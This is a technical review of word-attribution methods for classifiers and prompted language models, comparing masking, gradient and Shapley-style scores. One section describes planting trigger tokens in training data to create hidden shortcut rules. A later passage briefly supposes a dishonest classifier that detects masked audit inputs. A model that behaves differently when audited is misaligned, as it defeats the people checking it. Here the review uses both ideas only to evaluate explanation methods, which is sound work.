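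Integrated gradients also did poorly when they checked it by masking. Masking the top 5% of the words it scored as supporting a dementia diagnosis lowered the predicted probability of dementia by less than 0.01, and masking the top half raised it by 0.03. The same method did better on an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same transcripts. They did not run these tests on the Partition SHAP scores, so it is unknown whether masking would have explained the model better.

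*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Lokker, 2026) reports the larger comparison. The classifier, a BERT-type model trained on biomedical text, predicts whether a clinical study is methodologically rigorous. Over 80,901 tokens from 200 texts, the scores from Partition SHAP and integrated gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 and a Pearson correlation of 0.37, which means that a linear function of one score accounts for only 13% of the variation in the other. Both methods still picked out sensible words, such as "randomized", "blind" and "cohort".

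The grouping in Partition SHAP may explain part of the gap. In Lokker's experiment, it ran the classifier only 86 times for a text of 512 tokens. That is too few runs to score every token separately, so groups of about six or more neighbouring tokens must often have shared a score. Integrated gradients gives each token its own score. Random masking of single tokens should therefore avoid this source of disagreement, though it would need far more than 86 runs. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.3, each score from 86 masks has a standard error of 0.065, which is probably larger than the effect of most single tokens in a text of that length.

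### A classifier trained on masked text

Masking tests are hard to interpret when the classifier has never seen masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, therefore include masked texts in training. They leave half the texts in each batch complete. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets with no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as long.

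When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masks roughly matched that baseline. In a statistical test on the models' internal activations, masked texts were consistently in-distribution only for the classifiers trained with masks.

To compare scores, Madsen and colleagues mask the highest-scoring tokens, recompute the scores of the remaining ones, and repeat until none are left. They measure how far the classifier's performance falls below its performance when tokens are masked in random order, and average this gap over the whole process. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for film reviews and for bAbI-2, a set of questions about short artificial stories. Higher values are better, and negative values mean that the score did worse than random order. The absolute versions ignore whether a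 token supports or opposes the class.

| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient × input, absolute | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that scores based on masking are consistently the most faithful. On film reviews, leave-one-out has a large lead only when the scores keep their signs. With absolute scores, it is just three points ahead of integrated gradients, and on bAbI-2 the two methods are level. Keeping the sign raised the result for leave-one-out on film reviews by 35 points, which is more than the gap between the two methods with either signed or absolute scores.

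Like a deletion curve, the test favours leave-one-out because it hides tokens in the same way that leave-one-out does. Recomputing the scores after each step makes the match even closer. Madsen and colleagues also used a beam search, which tries many masking orders and keeps the most damaging ones. It reached 56.4 on film reviews, only five points above leave-one-out. These results are strong evidence that leave-one-out finds damaging sequences of masks, but weaker evidence that gradients misdescribe the model.

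The results also don't establish that the new training makes scores more faithful. Madsen and colleagues didn't run the comparison on ordinary classifiers, because they consider the test invalid for those models.

Training the classifier at every masking rate should help random masking more than it helps any other score tested, because random masks at p = 0.5 hide half the tokens, and the classifier has seen texts with that many tokens hidden in training.

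However, a well-trained classifier of this kind learns to guess the label from whatever words remain visible, so words that are easy to infer from their neighbours score close to zero, as they do with input marginalisation. The method also requires control over training, so it cannot explain a classifier that someone else has already deployed.

### Agreement between translations

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested faithfulness without erasing anything. They reasoned that a faithful method should highlight matching words in a sentence and its translation, because a multilingual model treats the two similarly. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English sentence pairs, and explained the models' predictions for the same pairs in English, Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate program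 matched each English word with its translation, and they measured faithfulness as the average rank correlation between the English scores and the scores for the translations.

| Score for the top prediction | Keeps the sign | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | No | 0.72 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | No | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | No | 0.61 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | No | 0.57 |
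| Shapley values, sampled | Yes | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | Yes | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.15 |
| Gradient × input, mean | Yes | 0.06 |
| LIME | Yes | 0.04 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient scores are usually more faithful than masking scores. But every result above 0.5 in the table comes from scores that ignore signs, while all the masking scores keep them. Among signed scores, sampled Shapley values rank first, and occlusion ranks between the two gradient methods.

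The second row raises a more serious doubt about the test. Layer activation measures how strongly a token activates one layer of the network, regardless of which class the model predicts. It therefore cannot explain the prediction, yet it beats nearly everything else. Evidently, scores can be consistent between languages because they reflect stable properties of a word, such as how much meaning it carries, whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

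Sampling noise also puts LIME and Shapley values at a disadvantage, because two noisy estimates correlate less than the quantities they estimate, even when the model treats both languages identically. Random-mask scores would have the same problem. A fair test would first measure the correlation between two runs on the same English sentence, then compare the correlation between languages with that upper limit.

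### Tests on decoder-only models

Unlike BERT, the language models behind today's chatbots process text from left to right and predict the next token. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested word-importance scores on two such models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which answered questions with a fixed label word. The tasks used film reviews from IMDb and SST-2, and BoolQ's yes/no questions about a passage.

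Huang and Chan compared their own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, with other gradient scores, attention weights and two methods that alter the input. Value Zeroing sets one token's representation to zero at a time, which makes it similar to leave-one-out. ReAGent replaces tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa. None of the methods uses plain random masks.

In one experiment, *Word Importance from Random Masking* removes tokens 5% at a time, highest score first, and records how often the predicted label flips. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

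| Model and texts | Value Zeroing | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | **0.262** | 0.193 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| Llama, SST-2 | **0.346** | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.287 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.249 | **0.296** | 0.285 | **0.296** | 0.229 |
| Mistral, IMDb | **0.242** | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | **0.349** | 0.284 | 0.301 | 0.283 | 0.290 |
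| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.258 | 0.302 | 0.281 | **0.306** | 0.234 |

For both models, Value Zeroing did better than the gradient scores on film reviews, where several gradient scores did no better than a random order, but worse on the yes/no questions. The results therefore depended more on the task than on the model. Integrated gradients might have done better with more steps, but Huang and Chan used only 16 to save memory. Raw attention weights, which a single forward pass produces, also did well on film reviews.

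The paper's main subject is a different kind of test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, from 0 to 1, and measures how far the model's prediction moves from the one for the full text. An earlier version of this test had a serious bias toward methods that give high scores to everything, because they keep more of the text and the prediction then stays closer to the original. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores therefore got a better sufficiency result (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089) or Value Zeroing (0.032).

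Huang and Chan remove this bias by raising all the scores of a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the tokens on average. For example, squaring the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their mean from 0.47 to 0.28 without changing their order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

After the correction, every gradient score and Value Zeroing beat random scores on sufficiency for film reviews. On SST-2, averaged over the two models, Value Zeroing scored 0.53, integrated gradients 0.51 and random scores 0.43. The comprehensiveness results are much harder to trust, because random scores beat every established method on SST-2. Random scores averaged 0.39, compared with 0.37 for integrated gradients, 0.34 for gradient × input and 0.31 for Value Zeroing. These results therefore cannot be used to judge which of those methods is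 more faithful.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness across all five datasets, two of which involve writing free text. But Huang and Chan tuned the number of network layers it uses for each dataset and model, guided by the same measure they report, while the other methods mostly ran at default settings. Part of Grad-ELLM's lead may come from this tuning.

The corrected test has an interesting connection with random masking. If every token had the same score, the test would simply draw random masks at keep probability π. Now let token i have its own keep probability qᵢ, slightly different from π. The random-mask score is the derivative of the expected output with respect to the keep probability, so the expected output changes by about

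Σ (qᵢ − π) × random-mask score of i at keep probability π

Scores that follow the random-mask scores therefore produce the largest change for a given amount of variation in the qᵢ. If the test tracked the probability of the label, random masking would do well on it almost by definition, just as leave-one-out does on a deletion curve. A future comparison that recommended random masking based on this test would need support from a different kind of test.

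### Words planted in the training data

The cleanest comparisons use a classifier for which the experimenters know which tokens determine the predictions. Bastings and colleagues create such classifiers by planting a rule in the training data. They insert invented tokens into randomly chosen texts and label each text according to the rule. A faithful score should then rank the planted tokens first.

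They chose rules that resemble shortcuts in real data. Classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The experiments used three kinds of rule:

- **Single token.** One token always means a negative label and another always means a positive one.
- **Token in context.** These tokens determine the label only if a further special token appears in the same text.
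- **Ordered pair.** Two tokens appear together, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues applied the rules to SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and trained BERT and an older recurrent network on each. Texts with a rule made up a sixth of the enlarged datasets. The researchers also inserted single tokens from the two-token rules into ordinary texts, without changing the labels, to prevent the classifiers from treating texts with a rule as a separate kind of input.

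They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, every classifier reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. We can therefore conclude, without removing any words, that the planted tokens decided the predictions on the test texts.

Bastings and colleagues compared gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several versions. LIME is the closest to random masking, and they ran it with the mask token, the unknown-word token and deletion. They measured how many of the planted tokens appeared at the top of each ranking and how far down the ranking the last one appeared. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple rules, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked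 very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or the choice between logits and probabilities, could greatly change a method's results.

For the single-token rule, a short calculation shows what to expect of random masking. Suppose that the output is 1 whenever the planted token survives, whatever else the mask hides. Take any other word i, and consider only the masks that hide the planted token. Let a be the average output over those that keep i, and b the average over those that hide it. Then

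score of planted token = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)

score of word i = (1 − p)(a − b)

No output exceeds 1, so 1 − b is at least as large as a − b, and 1 − a is never negative. The planted token therefore scores at least as high as any other word at every keep probability. If a random-mask score fails this test, either it was computed from too few masks or the classifier doesn't apply the rule reliably to masked texts.

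The guarantee does not hold for rules that need two tokens. For example, a review might contain a planted pair that makes the output 1 when both tokens are left unmasked. If either is masked, the output is 0.85 with the word "superb" and 0.55 without it.

| Keep probability | Each planted token | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| Near 1 (leave-one-out) | 0.150 | 0 |

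At p = 0.5, three quarters of the masks remove at least one word of the pair, and "superb" then affects the output. Random masking therefore ranks "superb" first, although it has no influence on the prediction for the full text. A higher keep probability would help, unlike more masks. Anyone looking for multi-word shortcuts should therefore compute the scores at p = 0.9 as well as at 0.5.

### Other ways to supply a right answer

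Two papers from 2026 take the correct answers from language models instead of planting them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines part of a story with a scientific passage and a question that only the passage answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the relevant tokens in 2,000 such texts. A method's grade is the share of its scores that falls on the marked passage minus the share on the story.

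The comparison includes ContextCite, which, much like LIME, removes random parts of the text and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs. On four language models, ContextCite scored between −0.18 and −0.09, better than integrated gradients, which scored between −0.41 and −0.28. Taken at face value, these negative scores mean that both methods put more weight on the irrelevant story than on the answer.

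However, Pramanik and colleagues define their score as the difference between two shares of the same total, which has to lie between −1 and 1. They report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, their own method, and up to 3.78 for one of the other methods, so they must have calculated something else. Until this is resolved, the result doesn't reliably support random removal over gradients.

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) also tested their own method in *DMDINTEL*, using three language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment, hate speech and fake news. Their "SHAP" baseline is GradientSHAP, which uses gradients instead of masking, so the comparison provides no evidence about masking. GPT-4.1 produced the reference rankings by judging how important each word was to the label. Two people who ranked the words in some of the same texts mostly agreed with GPT-4.1, but this confirms only that the rankings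 are plausible.

The planted-token experiment by Bastings and colleagues doesn't require such a judge, because the rule is part of the classifier's training. Repeating it with random masks would be easy, requiring a modified dataset, one round of training and a few hundred texts to explain. It would show directly how often the method finds a known shortcut.

### Speed and practical use

Gradients are much faster than masking on long film reviews. Huang and Chan measured the average time per IMDb review on a single graphics card.

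| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds | Mistral-7B, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Attention weights, which need little more than one forward pass, took 0.31 seconds on Llama. At that speed, 1,000 random masks would take about five minutes per review, though running many masked texts in one batch would reduce this considerably. Five minutes is acceptable for a single disputed decision, but masking 100,000 reviews would take almost a year, compared with less than a day for a gradient score.

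Gradients also give more stable results than masking. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) found integrated gradients stable on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, while KernelSHAP varied noticeably between runs. This agrees with the repeated-run experiments on BERT, although Kancharla reports no scores.

In the medical study, the two established methods, integrated gradients and Partition SHAP, differed mainly in speed. Lokker masked the tokens with positive scores from the highest down and averaged the fall in the predicted probability of rigour. For tokens with negative scores, Lokker averaged the rise. Integrated gradients scored 0.225 overall and Partition SHAP 0.222, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.02. Integrated gradients did better on words that supported rigour, and Partition SHAP did better on words that counted against it. Integrated gradients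 with thirty steps took less time than Partition SHAP, and Lokker considers both suitable for use alongside the classifier.

The two methods can be equally faithful even though their scores have a correlation of only 0.37, because the faithfulness test depends only on the order in which tokens are removed. In a text of 400 tokens, the methods can disagree about hundreds of nearly neutral ones and still remove the few influential words early. Either method works for readers who need only the main evidence. To find out whether one particular word mattered, it is better to mask that word directly in several contexts.

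Lokker also tested whether GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, could do the masking itself. GPT-4o could call a function that masked any tokens it chose and returned the classifier's output. It first masked each token individually. In each of ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, with access to all earlier results. It then assigned a score to each token, 20 tokens at a time. Lokker ran one version in which GPT-4o was given the text and another in which it was given only the position numbers.

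Both versions did badly, with faithfulness scores of 0.029 and 0.025, and their word scores were almost uncorrelated with those from the established methods. Reversing the signs made the results worse, so GPT-4o had not simply swapped positive and negative. Each explanation cost about a dollar and took longer than either alternative.

After the opening round, GPT-4o had the classifier's output with each single token masked, which is all that leave-one-out requires. A short program could have subtracted those outputs from the original one to get an exact leave-one-out score for every token. The problem was that GPT-4o had to keep track of hundreds of results and write out the scores as text. A language model can still help choose which words or phrases to mask, but ordinary code should calculate the scores.

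## Masking the prompts of large language models

Many text classifiers are now general-purpose language models that answer a prompt. The prompt contains an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word", followed by the text to classify. Commercial interfaces hide the model's gradients and attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out, so users depend on masking to score the words. Masking is also harder with these models because the interface may return only the answer, without the probability of each label. Identical calls can return different answers, since the model samples each token from the probabilities it has computed. The prompt also includes words that are part of the instruction rather than the text to classify.

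### Choosing what to mask

Leap Laboratories, an AI interpretability company, gives an example in which the instruction affected the answer. Leap told GPT-3.5 that Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and that John then enters the room, asked what John thinks is in the box, and ended the prompt with "Answer in 1 word". GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly. Leap's open-source library, PIZZA, masked parts of the prompt and gave "word" a score of 0.31 and "1" a score of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for each token of "pencils", which should have decided the answer. When Leap changed the instruction, the answer improved, though "apple" still had the highest score, 0.36.

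When explaining how a model classifies a text, it is best to leave the instruction intact. Otherwise, many masks will hide the question or the names of the labels, and the model will reply with something that isn't a label. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore leave system prompts, templates and, in question answering, the question itself out of the masking. Their method, MExGen, masks words by deleting them.

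A language model can also comment on a placeholder or on missing words instead of classifying the text. Adding a sentence to the instruction to say that some words are missing may prevent this, but the prompt with the full text then needs the same sentence.

### Turning an answer into a number

Every masking score requires a number for each masked text. A prompted model offers three main options.

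| Number | What the user needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | Token probabilities | Little, if the model answers with the label straight away |
| Share of repeated answers that give the label | Answers only | Small changes, especially near 0 and 1 |
| Similarity to the response for the full text | Answers and a similarity measure | The difference between a new decision and new wording |

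The label probability is the best choice when it is available. But if the interface lists only the few most likely tokens, a mask that changes the prediction can push the original label off the list. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the label's probability also depends on that reasoning, so the user has to average it over several runs.

Counting answers estimates the same probability if the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is 1. At a temperature of 0.2, when there are two possible labels, a label with a probability of 0.60 appears in 88% of answers. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the user sees only the predicted class. Even at a temperature of 1, detecting small changes takes many answers. Distinguishing a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.97, at two standard errors, takes about 390 answers to each prompt.

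Similarity measures are designed for longer responses. With one-word answers, a measure based on shared words is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so it gives no more information than comparing the labels directly. When answers are longer, the measure treats "Negative, because the plot drags" and "Negative, because of the poor acting" as different, although the decision is the same.

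Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how well similarity can replace probabilities. They explained summaries and answers to questions using five measures that need only the text of the response, and compared the resulting rankings with those based on log-probabilities. Spearman's correlation was between 0.37 and 0.58 across two models and two datasets. They recommend using log-probabilities when they are available. Of the five measures, BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by meaning, came closest to the log-probability rankings overall.

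In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful and 35% the log-probability ones, though participants could only judge how convincing the explanations looked. For a classifier with fixed labels, counting answers is better than measuring similarity because the count directly estimates the label's probability.

### Many masks or many answers

Random answers add a second source of noise. Suppose that a user draws M masks and asks for R answers to each. Let σ_m² be the variance of the label's probability between masks, and σ_a² the average variance between single answers to the same masked text. At a keep probability of 0.5, the standard error of a score is about

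2 √((σ_m² + σ_a² / R) / M)

With a fixed budget of C = M × R calls, this equals

2 √((R σ_m² + σ_a²) / C)

which is smallest when R is 1. Another answer to the same mask reduces only the noise from the answers, while a new mask reduces both kinds.

For example, suppose that the label's probability averages 0.6 over all masks, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the user counts an answer as 1 when it gives the label and 0 otherwise, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.09 comes from the masks and 0.15 from the random answers. With 1,000 calls, the standard errors are:

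| Answers per mask | Masks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.088 |

With 20 answers per mask, the user would need about eight times as many calls to match the first row. If the interface returned the label's probability, 1,000 masks would give a standard error of 0.019. Without that probability, the user needs 0.24 / 0.09, or about 2.7, times as many calls to reach the same standard error.

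Single answers also make regression less useful, since regression can't remove the noise in the answers. If a linear model explains 80% of the variation between masks, regression reduces the variance of a score by 80% with label probabilities but by only 30% with single answers.

Repeating a prompt can pay off if the interface charges only once for reading it. If reading a masked prompt costs ten times as much as writing an answer, the best choice in this example is about four answers per mask. (In general it is the square root of σ_a² / σ_m² times the ratio of the two costs.)

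A user can measure the two kinds of noise by asking for two answers to each of the first hundred masks. The estimate of σ_a² is half the share of pairs that disagree. In the example, 30% of pairs would disagree. Subtracting σ_a² from the variance of single answers gives σ_m².

### TokenSHAP

The published method closest to plain random masking is TokenSHAP. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score the tokens of a prompt in four steps:

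1. Get the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Remove each token in turn, then draw further random subsets of the tokens, and get a response to each shortened prompt.
3. Measure how similar each response is to the original one, using the words they share, with rarer words counting for more.
4. For each token, subtract the average similarity without it from the average similarity with it, and normalise the results.

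Despite its name, the method doesn't estimate Shapley values. If the random subsets in step 2 are all equally likely, the difference in step 4 approaches the Banzhaf value. The text of the preprint by Horovicz and Goldshmidt describes a real Shapley estimator, which draws the subset's size first, but their algorithm doesn't use it.

Always including the prompts with one token missing also distorts the scores. Suppose that a 20-word prompt is masked in 100 ways, 20 with one word missing and 80 with random subsets of the words, and that the similarity averages 0.9 for the nearly complete prompts and 0.5 for the others. A word without any effect is present in 19 of the 20 nearly complete prompts, so the average similarity is 0.63 when it is present and 0.51 when it is absent. Its score is the difference, 0.12, instead of 0. The scores of other words rise by a similar amount, so the ranking changes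 little, but a score of 0 no longer means that a word has no effect.

The number of subsets is also a problem. The preprint sets it as a share of all possible subsets, so a share of 10% means 104,857 calls for a 20-word prompt. The published algorithm caps the total at the number of tokens, and the prompts with one token missing already reach that cap. As written, the algorithm never draws a random subset and ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. The cap is probably a misprint, because Horovicz and Goldshmidt also report an experiment with different shares of random subsets.

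That experiment compared the estimates with scores computed from all subsets. When the sample left out the prompts that lack one token, estimates from small samples were mostly noise, and accuracy began to improve once about 40% of the subsets were sampled. A percentage is a poor guide for other prompts because sampling error depends on the number of subsets sampled, not on the length of the prompt.

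The main test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A good method should give these words lower scores than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by the language model Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so their gap of 0.017 probably arose by chance, and TokenSHAP's gap is only 0.016 larger. The test also assumes that the inserted words don't matter, but a stray word can change a model's response.

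### Shapley properties when answers are random

Shapley values have their useful properties only if each masked text has one fixed output. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which properties remain when the model's output is random. They consider efficiency (the scores add up to the total change in output), symmetry (words with equal effects get equal scores) and the null property (a word with no effect gets zero).

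| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null property | Calls for 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, saved answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of 3 words | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Efficiency fails when the model generates a new answer each time the calculation uses the same partial text, because these answers enter with plus and minus signs that should cancel. In a text of two words, the output for the first word alone has weight +½ in one word's score and −½ in the other's. If the model answers "positive" (1) the first time and "negative" (0) the second, the sum of the scores is off by 0.5. Saving and reusing the first answer makes the terms cancel, but Naudot and colleagues warn that reuse can make the model look less random than it is.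 Averaging several answers reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

The failure is less serious than it looks, because the errors average out to zero over many runs. But the "yes" entries for symmetry and the null property are weaker guarantees than they seem, because the proofs assume that the recorded outputs are equal. Even if a word has no effect on the label's probability, the answers with and without it can differ by chance, which gives the word a nonzero score. Saving answers doesn't prevent this, because the text with the word and the text without it are separate prompts.

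Random-mask scores don't have the efficiency property, so the only benefit of reusing saved answers is a lower bill. If the same mask comes up twice in a short text, a new answer is more informative than the saved one.

Naudot and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-4.1-mini named a disease from a list of symptoms, and they treated each symptom as one unit. The scores from saved answers stayed closest to those from new answers as the number of symptoms changed, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated most. The reference scores were noisy because they came from random answers.

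### Replacing words with close neighbours

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace words instead of hiding them. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, asks GPT-4 for several near-synonyms of a word and puts each one into the prompt in turn. It collects a set of answers to the original prompt and another to each changed prompt, 40 each in the sample code. It then turns the answers into embeddings and measures how far the two sets lie apart:

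energy distance = 2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within the first − average distance within the second

To check whether chance could explain the result, the method shuffles the answers between the two sets 500 times and counts how often the distance between the shuffled sets is at least as large as the original distance.

The energy distance is simpler when the answers are fixed labels. Let the distance between two answers be 0 if their labels match and 1 if they don't. If a share P of the original answers and a share Q of the new ones are positive, the energy distance is 2(P − Q)². Squaring removes the sign, so the score doesn't show which label the word supports. With 40 answers in each set, a drop in the positive share from 0.9 to 0.7 is about 2.3 standard errors, so the test would often miss smaller changes.

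The method measures something different from masking. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" hardly changes a review, so "terrible" can score near zero even if the label depends on it. A high score means the decision depends on the exact wording, which is often a fault. In one example, a model giving legal advice was sensitive to the name of the accused. An auditor could test a moderation classifier the same way, by swapping one group's name for another's.

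Replacing words with synonyms also leaves no gaps for a dishonest classifier to detect. For audits that use masking, Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that someone other than the model's developer choose the masks and be allowed many calls to the model.

Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute the low correlations to differences between the models, but noise could produce the same result. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and a ranking of such words is mostly random. The reported p-values also need care because the method averages them over synonyms, and an average of p-values has to be doubled to remain a valid p-value.

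### Masking the instructions

In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) masked words in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They replaced one word at a time with an underscore, collected three answers at a temperature of 1, and measured each answer's length, reading ease and closeness to a topic. The same approach could show which sentence of a written policy most affects a moderation classifier's decisions.

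As a test, the researchers added phrases with a predictable effect, such as "Give a detailed answer", to the prompts of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B. They expected that whenever the phrase as a whole had a large effect, at least one of its words would get a high score. The phrase's effect and its words' scores were positively correlated in every combination of model, dataset, phrase and measure.

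In most cases the highest word score exceeded the effect of the whole phrase. The main exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo with "Respond in the form of a long story". Hackmann and colleagues suggest that the model needs the full phrase, but then removing "long" or "story" would destroy the entire effect, and the word would score high. More likely, each word makes the answer longer by itself, so removing one leaves part of the effect. Masking several words at once, which Hackmann and colleagues propose as a next step, would show which explanation is right.

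The formula takes the absolute difference between two answers before averaging, which is a flaw for any model with random answers, because random differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the lengths of answers to the same prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 words. A masked word with no effect then gets an average score of 34, and a word that makes answers 30 words longer gets 42. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because both averages stay the same.

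Noise may also explain part of the test result. The highest of several noisy scores will often exceed the effect of the whole phrase, and both numbers may be higher for prompts whose answers vary more. Averaging the differences before taking the absolute value would fix this.

### Long texts and the number of calls

Long texts often have only a few important passages, so MExGen scores sentences first and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It masks at most two or three units at once and uses five to ten masks per unit.

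Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with Partition SHAP, which got at least as many model calls, on eight combinations of model and dataset. They removed up to 20% of the tokens, most important first, and measured how much the output changed. All versions of MExGen beat Partition SHAP in seven of the eight combinations. The version that left out one unit at a time scored slightly lower than the others. For one summarisation model, it scored 13.1, compared with 13.6 and 13.8 for the versions that mask several units and 9.4 for Partition SHAP. The test removes only small parts of the text, which suits methods that do the same.

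Masking only a few units at once keeps the texts natural but has the same weakness as leave-one-out. In "witty tender gripping film", masking at most two words always leaves at least one word of praise, so the invented classifier's output never falls below 0.90. Similarly, if three sentences praise a film, a procedure that splits only high-scoring sentences may discard all three. Hiding about half of the sentences at random avoids this.

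PIZZA uses a similar search, starting with large overlapping chunks. According to Leap, it needs a fraction of one call per token when about a tenth of the tokens matter, but can need four or more with poor settings. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) goes from documents to sentences to words, and computes Banzhaf scores at keep probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. It cuts the time for token scores from hours to minutes, partly by checking whether the model would repeat an answer it had already given, instead of generating each answer from scratch. This requires running the model oneself. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) also requires this, because it trains a network to imitate LIME and SHAP scores using the classifier's internal embeddings.

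Suppose a text has 300 words, in 20 sentences of 15 words each, and the user wants a gap of 0.05 between two words' scores to equal two standard errors. When masks hide half the words, the label's probability averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, as before.

| Method | Calls if the interface returns probabilities | Calls with one random answer each |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 301 | 45,600 |
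| Random masks on all words | 1,152 | 3,072 |
| Random masks on sentences, then on the words of the top three | 576 | 2,400 |

When the model's answers are random, leave-one-out needs far more answers than any other method. If the label's probability is about 0.95 with one word missing, each of the 300 prompts needs 152 answers, and each answer helps to score only one word.

The last row assumes that gaps of 0.10 are enough to separate the sentences. In the second stage, the other 17 sentences stay visible, so the probability varies less, here averaging 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15. This halves the number of calls when probabilities are available. With random answers the saving is smaller, because most of the noise in the second stage comes from the answers. The final scores also mean something different, since they measure each word's effect while most of the text is present.

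Other methods need widely varying numbers of calls on the same text. With ten masks per unit, MExGen would take 820 calls, 200 for the sentences and 620 after splitting three of them into words. A sliding window of three words takes 2,384 calls. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis takes 36,040 calls with three synonyms per word and 40 answers per prompt. The algorithm in TokenSHAP's preprint would take about 2 × 10⁸⁹ calls with a sampling share of 10%.

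### Asking the model which words mattered

A user can also ask the model to name the important words, which takes a single call. Tan, Cheung and colleagues tested this in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), using GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B on 100 texts from each of three sets of reviews. In one variant, the model first reversed the review's sentiment with as few edits as possible, then used both versions to choose the important words.

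To grade the chosen words, they replaced them with gaps, had the model fill the gaps so as to reverse the sentiment, and checked whether the model's classification changed. For GPT-4o without the rewriting step, these were the shares that changed:

| Reviews | Average length in words | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11 | 0.69 | 0.93 | – |
| SST-2 | 18 | 0.62 | 0.81 | – |
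| IMDb | 213 | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The rewriting step raised the share for one word on SST-2 from 0.62 to 0.69, but most other gains were smaller. With 100 reviews, each share has a standard error of up to 0.05, so many of these gains could be due to chance.

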